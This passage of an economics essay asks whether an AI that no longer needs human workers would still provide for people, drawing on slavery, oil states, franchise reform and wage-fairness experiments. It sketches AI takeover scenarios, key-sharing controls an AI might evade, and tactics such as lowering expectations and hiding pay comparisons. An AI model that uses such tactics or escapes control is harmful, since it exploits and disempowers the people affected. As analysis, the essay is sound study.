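Democracy is a better objection, because voters can demand a share of the wealth whether or not they produce any of it. Drago and Laine agree and think democracy is probably necessary for escaping the curse, but they expect it to be harder to keep once governments no longer need people as workers, soldiers or officials. Trammell is more hopeful, partly because many people could keep the power to destroy things after losing the power to produce them. The commenter who expects AIs to own the capital replies that biological weapons endanger people more than they endanger machines,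 and that a government that feared such weapons would have a reason to keep the population small.

Drago and Laine also assume that powerful actors don't look after people out of kindness. But officials, shareholders and voters often have consciences, and in a much richer society generosity would take a smaller share of their wealth. The argument therefore applies better to an AI without a conscience, which has only the two reasons they list, than to the governments and companies they describe.

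If people lose their power as workers, they might get it another way. *The benevolence of the butcher* suggests giving everyone part of a cryptographic key that AI systems would need to carry out an order. Suppose the zinc machine can't run without codes from any sixty of the town's hundred people. Cora's code counts for as much as Ada's, even though Cora digs nothing. But the machine needs only sixty codes, so it would satisfy the sixty people who asked for least and could ignore the other forty. Requiring ninety codes would protect more people, but would also let any eleven shut the mine. The scheme would work only if the machine's designers built it in from the start and the machine could never get around it.

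### People's work in late 2026

Human labour was still far from worthless at the end of 2026. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, studied payroll records for millions of American workers up to June 2026 and found no widespread job losses across the economy. But employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI was 19% lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with that of young people in less exposed work. This gap had widened steadily since the researchers first reported it in August 2025. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. SIEPR, a Stanford economic policy institute, notes that other researchers have found similar effects on young people's hiring in the United States and Britain.

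An Irish government report, described in Gizmodo's *AI Is Starting to Show an Impact in Early Career Jobs*, also found that employers had adjusted mainly by hiring fewer people rather than dismissing existing staff. Gizmodo adds that companies that blamed AI for layoffs have been accused of using it as a scapegoat, so their announcements are weak evidence of AI's effects.

A 19% gap between two groups of young workers can widen because exposed occupations lose jobs or because other occupations hire more, so it doesn't mean that AI has destroyed 19% of the jobs in exposed occupations. The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) concludes that studies can't yet determine AI's total effect, since the technology is new and firms' use of it remains modest. Genre and Parpais report for the Banque de France, the country's central bank, on a survey of some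 7,000 French firms in early 2026. Two thirds of those with at least twenty employees used generative AI, mostly in support functions, and firms expected it to reduce employment moderately over the next three years.

The pattern among young workers could mean that employers have less reason to invest in people. A firm often loses money on a beginner and recovers it once the beginner has learned the job, so it has less reason to hire one if it expects AI to do the experienced work too. But the figures would look much the same if AI were better at beginners' tasks than at senior workers' tasks, and then experienced people could remain valuable for a long time.

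AI also still depends on a lot of physical work. People mine the metals for its chips, run the chip factories, build data centres and repair the power lines that supply them. An AI that could do mental work but not physical work would stop needing lawyers before miners. If it wanted more computing power, it would have good reason to keep these physical workers healthy and trained. They could also make demands on behalf of others, as Ada did for Cora. Drago and Laine expect their bargaining power to shrink as robots improve.

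## What rulers and owners without scruples have done

In the models, an AI that still needed miners would keep them fit because fit miners produced more zinc. We can check this reasoning against history, because some people have held nearly complete power over others whose output they wanted. None of these people had a λ of exactly zero, but many cared so little for those under them that their choices show roughly how someone motivated only by gain would act.

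### Feeding slaves who could work

The slave owners of the American South come closest to an AI without a conscience. An owner took what a slave produced, owned her for life and owned her children too, so he had a large and lasting financial interest in her health. In *Time on the Cross* (1974), the economists Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman argued that planters were capable businessmen who fed, housed and rewarded their slaves well because it was profitable. The New York Review of Books quoted their estimate that the average slave's diet contained over 10% more energy than free men's diets did in 1879. They also thought whipping was uncommon, because planters tried to use force "not cruelly, but optimally".

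Sutch (2018), in *The Economics of African American Slavery*, recalls that he and other economic historians tried to reproduce these results and mostly failed. Weiss, in *Time on the Cross*, a review essay named after the book, reports that the figure of 0.7 whippings per worker per year came from a single plantation, and that the historian Herbert Gutman calculated from the same records that a whipping took place there every four or five days. With more than a hundred workers, both figures could be roughly right. But a whipping frightens everyone who sees it, so an owner who used force "optimally" might not need many.

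Sutch accepted that slaves' food gave them enough energy for their work, but thought it lacked variety and important nutrients. Schneider (2017) reports in *Children's growth in an adaptive framework* that others found too little iron and calcium in the diet. An owner who cared only about work might well choose such a diet, since he would notice a deficiency only when it slowed someone down.

The two sides had argued mainly about working adults. Steckel (1986), in *A Peculiar Population*, found that nourishment differed most between age groups. The evidence comes from shipping records. Congress banned the import of slaves from 1808 but let owners ship them along the coast, and captains had to list each slave's age, sex and height so that officials could detect smuggling. Steckel (2004), in *Fluctuations in a Dreadful Childhood*, collected the records of 146,168 people and compared their heights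 with modern standards. The table gives the percentage of modern people of the same age and sex who would be shorter than the average slave.

| Age | Male | Female |
|---|---|---|
| 3–4 | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 5–9 | 1.2% | 1.8% |
| 10–14 | 1.7% | 1.3% |
| 15–19 | 3.0% | 15.8% |
| 23–49 | 16.9% | 24.7% |

Children this stunted usually become very short adults, but these children made up much of the lost height after they began working at about ten. According to Schneider, planters' guides and farming journals describe larger rations, more meat, better clothes and new shoes for children who worked in the fields.

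Steckel calculated whether owners would have gained by feeding younger children better. More pork would have produced taller and more valuable adults. But even if it had also halved the death rate and let children start work at eight, the investment would have returned only 1.2% a year. Fogel and Engerman put the return on buying a slave at 10%, and Sutch's best estimate for slavery across the South is 6% to 8%. An owner who could earn 10% elsewhere would act as though his discount factor were about 0.91, and feeding the children better made financial sense only if it was at least about 0.99. So an owner could let them go hungry without being short-sighted, and a very patient AI might do the same if it had a better investment.

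Babies fared worst. Mothers usually had a month off after giving birth. After that, those on large plantations came back from the fields only two or three times a day to breastfeed. Owners often gave no ration for children under two, so parents had to feed them from their own rations. By 1989, Fogel and Engerman had accepted that children were the main victims of malnutrition. Fogel also blamed extraordinary infant death rates on owners who overworked pregnant women. Schneider thinks conditions in the womb were better than this suggests, because children badly nourished before birth don't normally catch up as well as these children did.

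Food may not be the whole explanation. Two of Steckel's critics, Coelho and McGuire, attribute 31% of the children's missing height to hookworm, a parasite that enters through bare feet. Steckel thinks this estimate is too high. Even if it is right, owners could have protected younger children by giving them shoes, as they did field workers. Historians also disagree about whether traders shipped unusually tall slaves, which would bias the height data. Steckel and Ziebarth (2016), in *Trader Selectivity and Measured Catch-Up Growth of American Slaves*, found that any such bias was negligible compared with the roughly four inches of catch-up growth. Pritchett and Freudenberger (2016), in *A Peculiar Sample*, reply that Steckel and Ziebarth misidentified some traders and so underestimated the bias. Schneider reviewed the dispute and concluded that correcting for the bias would leave the catch-up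 at least as large.

Owners also seem to have adjusted feeding or work to prices. *Optimal food allocation in a slave economy* (Rees, Komlos and colleagues, 2003) models an owner who allots food over a slave's life to maximize his own wealth. In such a model, the owner feeds slaves better when slaves or cotton become more valuable relative to food. Steckel found that young slaves grew faster about three years after the price of slaves rose relative to pork, but found no such effect for cotton. The test covers only 39 years, and most of the children in it were already old enough to work. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the old claim that owners gave up profits out of affection for their slaves.

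Owners could also gain by doing harm unrelated to food. Sutch reports that in a sample of 5,785 sales in New Orleans, only 40 included a husband and wife and 77% were of one person alone, although Fogel and Engerman had argued that planters benefited from keeping families together. Southern laws also prohibited teaching slaves to read. Schooling usually makes people more productive, but planters, like Galor's landowners, had reason to fear what educated workers might do.

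An AI that owned people's output might therefore treat most of its workers tolerably but their children terribly. The average enslaved woman was 158.9 centimetres tall, over two centimetres taller than rural English women transported to Australia as convicts, so someone who measured only adults would have thought the owners fairly generous.

### School meals for a stronger army

British governments had plenty of evidence around 1900 that many poor families were underfed. Charles Booth had surveyed poverty in London and Seebohm Rowntree in York, but Burnett writes in *First World War* that their findings had little direct effect on the government. Ministers worried more about the army's trouble finding fit recruits. During the Boer War in South Africa, the army rejected 38% of volunteers for defects such as weak hearts, poor eyesight and bad teeth, even after lowering the minimum height to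 five feet. Bulkley observed in *The Feeding of School Children* that the war made defects the country had tolerated in citizens "appear intolerable in soldiers".

The government appointed the Inter-Departmental Committee on Physical Deterioration in 1903. In its *Fitzroy Report* (1904), the committee made 53 recommendations, including that the state should take responsibility for feeding undernourished children. Nearly all of its 68 witnesses agreed. The committee found no good evidence that the nation as a whole was getting weaker, so the fear that led to its appointment was partly mistaken.

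Ministers were slow to act. According to Hansard (1905), the record of debates in Parliament, the education minister said in February that he had no plans to give local authorities more powers to feed children. Hansard also records that a member asked in March why the government had appointed five officials to go over much of the same ground again. Parliament passed a school meals act in December 1906, after a change of government. A Labour member had introduced the bill. The act allowed councils to feed children who were too hungry to benefit from their lessons, but didn't require them to.

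A planter who needed a strong worker could buy one whom somebody else had fed. Britain couldn't easily buy a grown population, so it had more reason to feed its own children and wait ten years for the result. Likewise, an AI that depended on one town for its miners would have more reason to feed that town's children than an AI that could hire healthy adults from elsewhere.

But national strength can't explain all of this. Charities had been feeding schoolchildren since the 1860s, so some people plainly cared about them for their own sake. In 1908, Parliament approved pensions of up to five shillings a week for poor people over seventy, who would never fight and would seldom work again. The law excluded people who had habitually failed to work when they could. Cora would have qualified, partly because of her thirty years working underground, which the machine disregards. But many of these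 pensioners had relatives who voted, and many voters pitied them, so the pensions are poor evidence of what an AI without a conscience would do.

### Governments that live on oil

A government with enough oil can become rich without its citizens' work, so oil states are the closest thing to a test of the intelligence curse. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross studied 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those that relied more on oil exports tended to be less democratic, even after allowing for income and region. Ross suggested that oil money let governments keep taxes low, which gave people less reason to demand a say, and pay for large security forces. Oil also brought in money without creating the educated industrial workforce that often presses for democracy.

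Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed this in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). Because countries with oil differ from countries without it in many other ways, Haber and Menaldo followed each country over time, in some cases from 1800. They found no general tendency for resource wealth to make a country more autocratic. Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that foreign companies had kept much of the profit until governments took control of their oil in the 1970s. They found that oil did hinder moves to democracy after that. If they are right, the danger comes when the ruler controls the income, and the zinc machine would control it from the start.

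A government can be undemocratic and still build good schools, so these studies don't settle whether oil makes rulers neglect people. *Natural Resources, Education, and Economic Development* (Thorvaldur Gylfason, 2001) found that countries with more of their wealth in natural resources spent a smaller share of national income on education and had fewer children in secondary school. *Natural Resource Abundance and Human Capital Accumulation* (Jean-Philippe Stijns, 2006) measured resource wealth per person instead and found that countries with more of it had more education. The choice of measure matters because a poor country with few factories or skilled workers will have most of its wealth in land and minerals, even if these did nothing to keep its children out of school. Stijns's measure avoids that problem, and his results suggest that many governments spend part of their windfall on their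 people.

Rulers with oil wealth don't all neglect their people. Equatorial Guinea became one of Africa's richest countries per person after it found oil in the 1990s, yet its young children still died at a higher rate than those in much poorer Ghana. Gulf monarchies such as Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, by contrast, give their citizens free schooling, health care and well-paid government jobs. Foreigners do most of the work there and get much less. A ruler who wanted only to maximise output would do nearly the reverse, giving more to the workers. The Gulf rulers look after the people whose loyalty they want, and they spend more when they are nervous. In 2011, as revolts spread through the Arab world, Saudi Arabia announced about $130 billion of spending on housing, jobs and other benefits.

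Norway is the usual counterexample. It had been a democracy for generations when companies found oil off its coast in 1969, and it now saves much of the revenue in a public fund. Its voters can remove a government that wastes the money. Most Norwegians also work outside the oil industry and pay high taxes, so the state still depends on them. Norway's success gives people good reason to secure control of an AI before it stops needing them, but it offers less hope if the AI has never been accountable to anyone.

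### Sharing power to avoid a revolt

Rulers have sometimes given up wealth and power to people who could do them harm. Earl Grey, whose government extended the vote in Britain in 1832, said he was reforming "to preserve, not to overthrow". The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson explain such cases in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000). In their theory, poor people can seldom organise a revolt, but they may manage it after a bad harvest or a lost war. The rich can then offer them money, but have no reason to go on paying once the threat has passed. A vote is harder to take back, so it lets the rich make a promise that people can believe.

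A version of their argument for the zinc town shows when money is enough. Suppose that a successful revolt would bring the people 40 kilos of zinc a year from then on. If their discount factor is 0.9, that is worth

40/(1 − 0.9) = 400 kilos.

The machine can hand over at most 100 kilos in any year, and will do so only when the people are able to revolt. If the chance of this is q in each later year, its offer is worth

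100 × (1 + 0.9q/(1 − 0.9)) = 100(1 + 9q).

This reaches 400 when q is one third. If people can threaten the machine every other year, they will accept what it offers, because they know they can soon force it to give again. If they can threaten it only one year in ten, the offer is worth 190 kilos, so they will revolt unless they get some lasting control. The machine may therefore have to give more power to people who are usually weak than to people who are usually strong. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why imperial Germany, which had a powerful and well-organised socialist movement, introduced social insurance without becoming fully democratic.

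Some direct evidence supports the theory. *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution* (Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck, 2015) found that English constituencies closer to the farm workers' riots of 1830–31 were more likely to elect politicians who favoured reform. But fear may not have been the only motive. *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?* (Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico, 2004) argues that many wealthy voters wanted a larger electorate because politicians would then have to offer clean water and sewers instead of favours for a few. On this account, part of the elite gained from reform even without a threat of revolt.

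Acemoglu and Robinson's argument depends on two conditions, both of which could fail for an AI. People must be able to threaten the ruler at least occasionally, and the ruler must be able to give up power in a way it can't reverse. British reform was hard to reverse because judges, officials and soldiers would have had to help undo it. If the zinc machine held an election but kept control of the food, the mine and the guards, the townspeople would have no more reason to trust it than before.

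### How many supporters a ruler needs

Even a dictator needs people to collect taxes and guard the palace. Selectorate theory, set out in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003) by Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith and colleagues, calls the people whose support keeps a ruler in power the *winning coalition* and the larger group they come from the *selectorate*. In a one-party state, the selectorate might be every party member and the coalition a few dozen generals and officials. A large selectorate makes supporters easy to replace, so each can demand less.

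The size of the coalition affects how the ruler uses his resources. Suppose he has 100 kilos of zinc, which he can either divide among his supporters or spend on a well worth 2 kilos to everyone in town. With five supporters, he can give each of them 20 kilos, so he won't dig the well. With eighty, he could give each only 1.25 kilos, so the well is the better way to keep them loyal. The well becomes the better choice once he has more than fifty supporters, and Cora then gets clean water even if nobody needs her support.

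This makes the scheme that gave each of the town's hundred people a code look better. The machine needed codes from only sixty people and could ignore the other forty. But when the machine has sixty supporters, the well pleases them more than separate payments would, and the machine can't easily keep the other forty from drinking. Those forty would still get no rice, or anything else the machine could hand out person by person.

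Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues compare Leopold II's two governments. As king of Belgium, he needed the support of an elected parliament, and during his reign the country limited child labour and greatly extended the vote. In the Congo, which he ruled as his private property from 1885 to 1908, he needed the support of few people besides his agents and soldiers. They took hostages and killed people to make villages deliver rubber. Leopold ruled both places, so a difference in conscience can't explain the contrast, although racism surely explains some of it.

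The Congo also fits Olson's theory of the stationary bandit poorly, because Leopold wanted output but let his agents ruin the people who produced it. He had reason to hurry, since rubber plantations in Asia would soon bring down the price of wild rubber. His agents had even more reason, because they earned commission on what they collected and most would leave within a few years. An AI with a long-term interest in a town could make the same mistake if it ruled through human or artificial managers and rewarded them for how much zinc the town produced each month.

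The statistical evidence for selectorate theory is less secure than the examples. Countries with large coalitions provide more public services, but most are also democracies, which differ from dictatorships in other ways. Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone, in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival* (2008), found that many of the original results disappeared when they controlled for democracy properly. The theory's creators replied with new tests in which coalition size still mattered for many outcomes.

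### Where an AI would differ

All these rulers lived among people with consciences and usually had some conscience themselves. Foreign campaigners publicised the killings in the Congo, and Belgium took the territory from Leopold in 1908. Sympathy of this kind wouldn't move an AI without a conscience, though it might still move the people whose help the AI needed. But human rulers also had hatreds, and some slave owners hurt people out of anger or for pleasure, even when it lowered their profits. An AI with λ at exactly zero would have none of these motives, so we may overestimate the cruelty it would commit for no gain if we judge it by history.

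Rulers also grew old and worried about their heirs. An AI that expected to last might invest in children whom a dying king would neglect, if it had no better use for the food. Reformers have often won concessions when rulers were weak, but an AI might never be weak in that way. A king who lost his army's loyalty also lost his power, whereas an AI with robot guards could stay in power without any human support.

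The most serious difference is that human rulers usually couldn't replace their subjects. Caribbean sugar planters came closest, because for most of the eighteenth century they could keep buying people from Africa. Deaths among the people they enslaved exceeded births. If the enslaved population of the American South had followed the West Indian pattern, it would have been only 186,000 in 1800 instead of over a million, according to The New York Review of Books. Brutal sugar work and tropical diseases would have killed many people in any case, so the supply of replacements explains only part of this gap. But some planters openly calculated that it was cheaper to buy a new adult than to raise a child.

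## Whether unfair treatment makes people produce less

Planters who could buy new workers had little reason to care what their existing workers thought of them. An AI that can't replace its miners has more reason to consider what they think. In a poor village, an AI that maximises output pays efficiency wages because hungry miners can't dig. But even a well-fed miner may not bother to dig if she thinks the AI has cheated her. Her sense of fairness therefore affects how much zinc the mine produces, so the AI has to take it into account even if it has no sense of fairness itself.

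George Akerlof and Janet Yellen turned this idea into a theory in *The Fair Wage-Effort Hypothesis and Unemployment* (1990). In its simplest form, a worker who thinks a wage of w* is fair, and gets a lower wage w, gives only w/w* of her full effort. If she would dig y kilos at full effort, the machine keeps

y(w/w*) − w = w(y/w* − 1).

As long as she digs more than she thinks she should earn, the bracket is positive, so the machine gains by raising w until it reaches the fair wage, w*. It then pays her exactly w*, even though it doesn't care about fairness.

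Real workers may react less strongly than that. Let s be the percentage by which output falls for each one per cent that pay falls short of the fair wage. An extra kilo of pay then brings in sy/w* kilos of zinc, so paying the fair wage is worthwhile only if

s > w*/y.

If a miner digs 12 kilos and thinks 6 would be fair, the machine gains from treating her fairly only if s is above 0.5. If she would be content with 3, s only has to be above 0.25. The machine therefore has most reason to be fair to people who produce a lot and ask for little. The size of s has to be measured by experiment.

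### Unequal pay in Indian workshops

Workers may judge their pay against what their colleagues get. Breza, Kaur and Shamdasani tested this in *The Morale Effects of Pay Inequality* (2018) by hiring 378 people in India for a month of manufacturing work. They put the workers in teams of three and ranked them by how much they produced at the start. Everyone in a team made the same product, for a daily wage that didn't depend on output. In some teams, chosen at random, all three then got the same wage. In the others, the most productive got slightly more and the least productive slightly less. Some of the equal teams got the lowest of these wages, so the researchers could compare people who earned the same amount and differed only in what their teammates earned.

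Breza and colleagues found that when workers made products whose output was hard to compare by eye, unequal pay cut output by 0.45 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely output normally varies) and attendance by 18 percentage points. Workers lost the day's wage when they stayed home, so they were giving up money to avoid the workplace. They also became worse at cooperating with one another, even when cooperation would have benefited them.

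Unequal pay had no discernible effect on any of this where workers could clearly see that their better-paid colleagues produced more. Fehr, Goette and Zehnder offer a possible explanation in *The Behavioral Economics of the Labor Market*. People compare what they and others get with what they think each is entitled to, and a visible difference in output can make them think someone is entitled to more. The workers seem to have judged pay by contribution rather than insisting on equal outcomes.

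The zinc machine can therefore pay Ada twice as much as Bram without causing resentment if everyone can see that she digs twice as much. But suppose they work in separate shafts, where Bram can't see how much she digs, and he digs 12 kilos a day for a wage of 6 kilos. If he resents Ada's pay and stays at home on 18 more days in every hundred, the machine loses 108 kilos after saving his wages, or about 1.1 kilos a day. The machine would gain by raising his wage by anything less than that if the raise removed the resentment. A board at the pithead showing how much each miner had dug might also remove it, at very little cost.

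### Paying people four days early

Treating workers better can also raise output without changing what they think of their employer. For *Do Financial Concerns Make Workers Less Productive?* (2024), Kaur, Mullainathan and colleagues hired 408 poor men in the Indian state of Odisha during months when there was little farm work. About 70% of the men had debts, and 86% were worried about money. The men spent two weeks stitching leaves into disposable plates for restaurants and earned a fixed amount per plate, plus a small daily wage.

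One group got all its earnings on the twelfth and last working day. The other got what it had earned so far on the eighth or ninth day and the rest on the twelfth. The early payment was about as much as the men had typically earned in the previous month, and many spent some of it at once on debts, food, clothing and fuel. From the next day, the group paid early produced 6.9% more than the other group, and its output stayed higher until the job ended. The gain was larger among the poorest men.

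Mistakes on the plates gave some clue to the reason. When a man's attention wanders, he has to pull out stitches or patch a gap with an extra leaf, and the researchers could count the marks this left. The marks became rarer after the early payment, although the evidence was clear only among the poorer men. In a separate test, Kaur and colleagues raised the rate per plate and lowered the daily wage to keep total earnings about the same. The men worked faster but made just as many mistakes. So early payment seems to have helped them concentrate, which a stronger incentive didn't do.

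Gratitude doesn't explain the result well. On the fifth day, the men learned when they would be paid, and those due to be paid early didn't speed up until they had the cash. The others didn't slow down when they saw colleagues paid first. Better food is also an unlikely cause, because it wouldn't raise output overnight and the researchers provided all the food at work.

An AI without a conscience would find this evidence more persuasive than most moral arguments. If its discount factor is 0.9 a year, paying wages four days early costs it about 0.1% of their value. The employer has to pay for the 6.9% extra output, but a small profit on each extra plate is enough to cover the cost of paying early. The experiment covers only a few days of relief, though, and men who were always paid early might start to worry about something else.

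Some of the men's worries were about other people. They described feeling guilty when they couldn't buy things for their children, and fearing that they couldn't pay the deposit if someone they loved had to go into hospital. If Cora were Bram's mother, the machine might gain by paying for her medicine, because Bram would stop worrying about it underground. It wouldn't have this reason to pay if her son were a bad miner or had moved away.

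### Generous wages and wage cuts

Akerlof proposed in 1982 that employment is partly an exchange of gifts, in which a firm pays more than it has to and the workers do more than they have to. Fehr, Kirchsteiger and Riedl tested this in a laboratory market in *Does Fairness Prevent Market Clearing?* (1993). Buyers named a price, and a seller who accepted it then chose the quality of the goods, which buyers had no way to enforce. Buyers offered prices well above the level at which supply would have matched demand, hoping for high quality in return, and on average they got it. Sellers who wanted only money would have supplied the worst quality, and buyers who expected that would have offered as little as they could.

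This generosity was harder to find in real jobs. Gneezy and List (2006), in *Putting Behavioral Economics to Work*, hired people to enter data for a library and to raise funds door to door, and surprised some of them with higher wages than agreed. Those workers tried considerably harder for the first few hours, but after that there was no difference, and the employers would have got more for the same money by paying the ordinary wage. In a field experiment with 266 employees, *When 3+1 > 4* found no discernible effect from offering a higher wage at the start, but offering a lower wage and adding an unexpected raise after people had accepted increased productivity for the whole job. A machine that learned from this would advertise low wages and raise them after people accepted.

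DellaVigna, List and colleagues (2021), in *Estimating Social Preferences and Gift Exchange at Work*, ran three experiments to find out why the results varied. In the first, they paid 446 people to stuff envelopes for charities in twenty-minute batches. For the last two batches, a charity that had paid $7 a batch gave some workers $14, some a thermos on top of the $7, and some only $3. None of these changes had a statistically significant effect on output. But even an extra 20 cents an envelope raised output by only 12%, so the experiment could easily have missed a real change in goodwill.

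The researchers therefore measured how long people work, which people can vary more freely. They hired 300 people for two hours, paid them, and asked whether they would stay for up to another hour. People who would earn nothing for the extra time stayed 2.5 minutes on average. An unexpected gift of $15 added 5.6 minutes, and a thermos added about as much. Paying 25 cents a minute added about 13 minutes. The gift therefore cost about $2.70 for each added minute, and the wage cost about 30 cents. A third experiment, with 2,000 people online, had similar results.

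These workers did care somewhat about the work itself. They stuffed envelopes 10% faster when a charity would use them than in training sessions where it wouldn't, but they hardly cared how much money each envelope would raise. DellaVigna and colleagues call this *warm glow*, a satisfaction in contributing that doesn't depend on how much the employer gains. People might not feel it if they worked for a machine whose goal was zinc.

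Pay cuts seem to affect output more than gifts do. In *Do Wage Cuts Damage Work Morale?*, Kube, Maréchal and Puppe (2013) hired people for a library job after telling them to expect about €15 an hour. Those who then got €10 produced over 20% less for as long as the job lasted, while those who got €20 produced no more than usual. A one-third pay cut that lowers output by a fifth makes s about 0.6. The employer saves €5 an hour but loses a fifth of the worker's output, so the cut saves money only if an hour's work is worth less than €25.

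The $3 charity in the envelope experiment made a deeper pay cut without any clear effect. Its workers had been switching between employers with different rates all day, so they may have had little idea what they were entitled to. *Gift Exchange in the Workplace* lists eight other reasons why such experiments disagree, including small samples, tiredness and workers' hopes of being hired again by the same employer, which would make them look more grateful than they are.

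On this evidence, a machine has a reason to avoid paying people less than they expect but little reason to pay them more. It would also gain by keeping their expectations low from the start, because Bram may resent losing his fourth bowl of rice much more than never having had it.

### Accepting less from a computer

People may also resent a low offer less when a machine makes it. Most of the evidence comes from the *ultimatum game*, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum, say $10, and neither player gets anything if the other rejects the proposal. Someone who cared only about money would accept a single dollar, but many people turn down small shares because they think them unfair.

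In *When Social Outcomes Aren't Fair* (1995), Sally Blount asked people for the smallest share of $10 they would accept. The average was $2.91 if the other player had chosen the division and stood to gain from it, but $1.20 if the division was random. In *The Neural Basis of Economic Decision-Making in the Ultimatum Game* (2003), Alan Sanfey and colleagues scanned the brains of 19 players. The players rejected offers of $1 or $2 significantly more often when they believed the offers came from a person rather than a computer. The anterior insula, a brain region associated with disgust and other unpleasant feelings, also responded more strongly to the human offers. In *Affective State and Decision-Making in the Ultimatum Game* (2006), Mascha van 't Wout and colleagues measured how much players sweated. The players sweated more in response to unfair offers than to fair ones, but only if the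 offers came from people.

How readily people accept low offers can change what a selfish player should offer. Suppose a player offers someone a share of $10, and people always accept $5 but accept $2 half the time from a person and four times out of five from a computer. A person who offers $2 will keep $8 half the time, or $4 on average, so a selfish person does better to offer $5 and keep the other $5. A computer that offers $2 will keep $6.40 on average, so a computer with the same goal does better to make the unfair offer.

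These games may exaggerate how forgiving people are toward computers. Someone who rejects a computer's offer usually takes no money away from anybody, so they have less reason to give up $2 to do it. *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines* (2025), by Alicia von Schenk, Victor Klockmann and Nils Köbis, examined this in an online experiment with 1,198 people. Players returned a machine's kindness or unkindness much more strongly if they knew that a person would receive its earnings. If that pattern carries over to work, people will tolerate less from software that cuts wages to benefit a company's shareholders than from software that nobody profits from. The zinc machine keeps its zinc for itself, so people might be less angry at it.

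Other experiments suggest the opposite. In *The Ultimatum Game as Measurement Tool for Anthropomorphism in Human–Robot Interaction* (2013), Elena Torta and colleagues had 138 people play online against a person, a humanoid robot or a computer. People rejected the computer's offers most often. In *The Consequences of AI Training on Human Decision-Making* (2024), Lauren Treiman, Chien-Ju Ho and Wouter Kool told some players that their answers would train an AI to make proposals. These players rejected more unfair offers, giving up their own money to teach the AI to be fair, even when they would never play against it again. Many kept rejecting more unfair offers after the training ended. People may therefore react more strongly to a machine when they can see that it learns from their reactions.

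People can also be less generous to machines. Fabian Dvorak and colleagues studied 3,552 people in *Adverse Reactions to the Use of Large Language Models in Social Interactions* (2025), using the ultimatum game and four other games. Players were less fair, trusting and cooperative when they knew that ChatGPT was making the other player's decisions, even though the other player was a real person who would get the money. An AI employer might face less resentment but also get less goodwill. The experiments on gifts suggest that an employer can manage without much of that goodwill.

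### An AI manager in Minecraft

Unlike a player who takes a second to reject an offer in a game, a worker has to go on working after bad news. In *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation*, Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) built a workplace inside Minecraft, a video game in which players dig up materials and make things from them. The 382 workers were experienced players who had some idea of how good they were. Each had three ten-minute rounds to make an iron pickaxe while a manager's avatar watched. After each round, the manager rated the worker as a beginner, intermediate or advanced, with bonuses of 0, 20 or 50 cents respectively.

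The researchers randomly assigned workers to one of four kinds of manager. The first was a human chosen from the players who did best in training. The second was a human who saw an AI's recommendation before deciding. The third was that same AI on its own, which followed rules written by people about how quickly a player should progress towards the pickaxe. The fourth was a different AI, a decision tree that had learned from people's ratings of recorded games. The workers had also rated themselves beforehand, and the last row below shows what they would have earned based on those ratings.

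| Who gave the rating | Beginner | Intermediate | Advanced | Average bonus per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 23% | 32% | 46% | 29¢ |
| Human advised by the rule-based AI | 17% | 52% | 31% | 26¢ |
| Rule-based AI | 11% | 88% | 1% | 18¢ |
| Decision-tree AI | 47% | 52% | 1% | 11¢ |
| Workers themselves | 8% | 61% | 31% | 28¢ |

The rule-based AI paid about 40% less than the human managers, yet its workers thought their ratings just as fair and showed no clear loss of motivation. Under a human manager, workers rated lower than they had rated themselves thought their rating much less fair than workers who got the rating they expected. The difference was considerably smaller under this AI. Dong and colleagues suggest that people are less likely to take a low rating as a sign of disrespect when it comes from something impersonal. When a human manager passed on ratings shaped by the same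 AI, workers reacted to disappointing ones much as they did under a human alone.

The decision tree cut bonuses by about 60%, and the workers it rated did think their ratings were less fair and reported lower motivation. So workers can object to their treatment even when software decides it, though the experiment doesn't show whether these workers minded the larger cut, the different way of judging them, or being called beginners.

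That last possibility also affects how we should read the main result. The rule-based AI called fewer people beginners than the human managers did, and it saved money mostly by almost never calling anyone advanced. Since 61% of the workers had rated themselves intermediate, many got what they expected, and they couldn't see that a human manager might have given them more. The AI may have avoided resentment partly by withholding praise that few people had counted on, and a human manager could do the same.

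The workers also had little financial reason to be angry. Each got $7.80 for taking part, and the average bonus over three rounds was 87 cents under a human and 54 cents under the rule-based AI, so the 40% cut reduced total earnings by only about 4%. People who need their wages for rent might look at such a cut more closely.

The evidence on motivation is also weaker than the title implies. Dong and colleagues asked workers how much they enjoyed the task, how hard they tried, how pressured they felt and how much choice they had. They also recorded what the workers did in the game but don't report whether output fell. They estimated that motivation fell slightly under the rule-based AI, half as much as under the decision tree, but the data can't rule out a larger decline. The workers were mostly young men, the job took forty minutes, and nobody could talk to anyone else. Workers who could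 compare their pay might have judged the AI differently.

Rebecca Schlund and Emily Zitek found stronger resistance to machines in *Algorithmic Versus Human Surveillance Leads to Lower Perceptions of Autonomy and Increased Resistance* (2024). In two of their experiments, people thought up ideas while either a person or an algorithm monitored them. Those monitored by the algorithm complained more and performed worse. Their task had no clear measure of success, whereas a Minecraft player can see whether the pickaxe is finished. People may accept a machine's judgement more easily when the work looks measurable. If so, miners paid by weight would accept an AI's judgement more easily than teachers would.

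### Hiding the comparison and shifting the blame

An employer who doesn't want to pay fairly can try to stop people from noticing. In *Inequality at Work* (2012), David Card and colleagues told some employees of the University of California about a website that listed everyone's salaries. Learning about existing pay differences made those who earned less than their co-workers less satisfied with their jobs and more likely to look for new ones, while those who earned more were no happier than before.

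Software makes this kind of secrecy easier because it can set a different rate for every worker and every job. Popular Information's *How companies are using AI to pay workers as little as possible* describes research by Veena Dubal, who found that ride-hailing and delivery companies use data on each worker to vary pay in ways the workers can't see, and may offer less to those likely to accept it. Equitable Growth's *How artificial intelligence uncouples hard work from fair wages* adds that outsiders know little about this software because its makers don't usually advertise that it can lower wages. A driver who never learns what another driver was paid for the same trip won't resent the difference.

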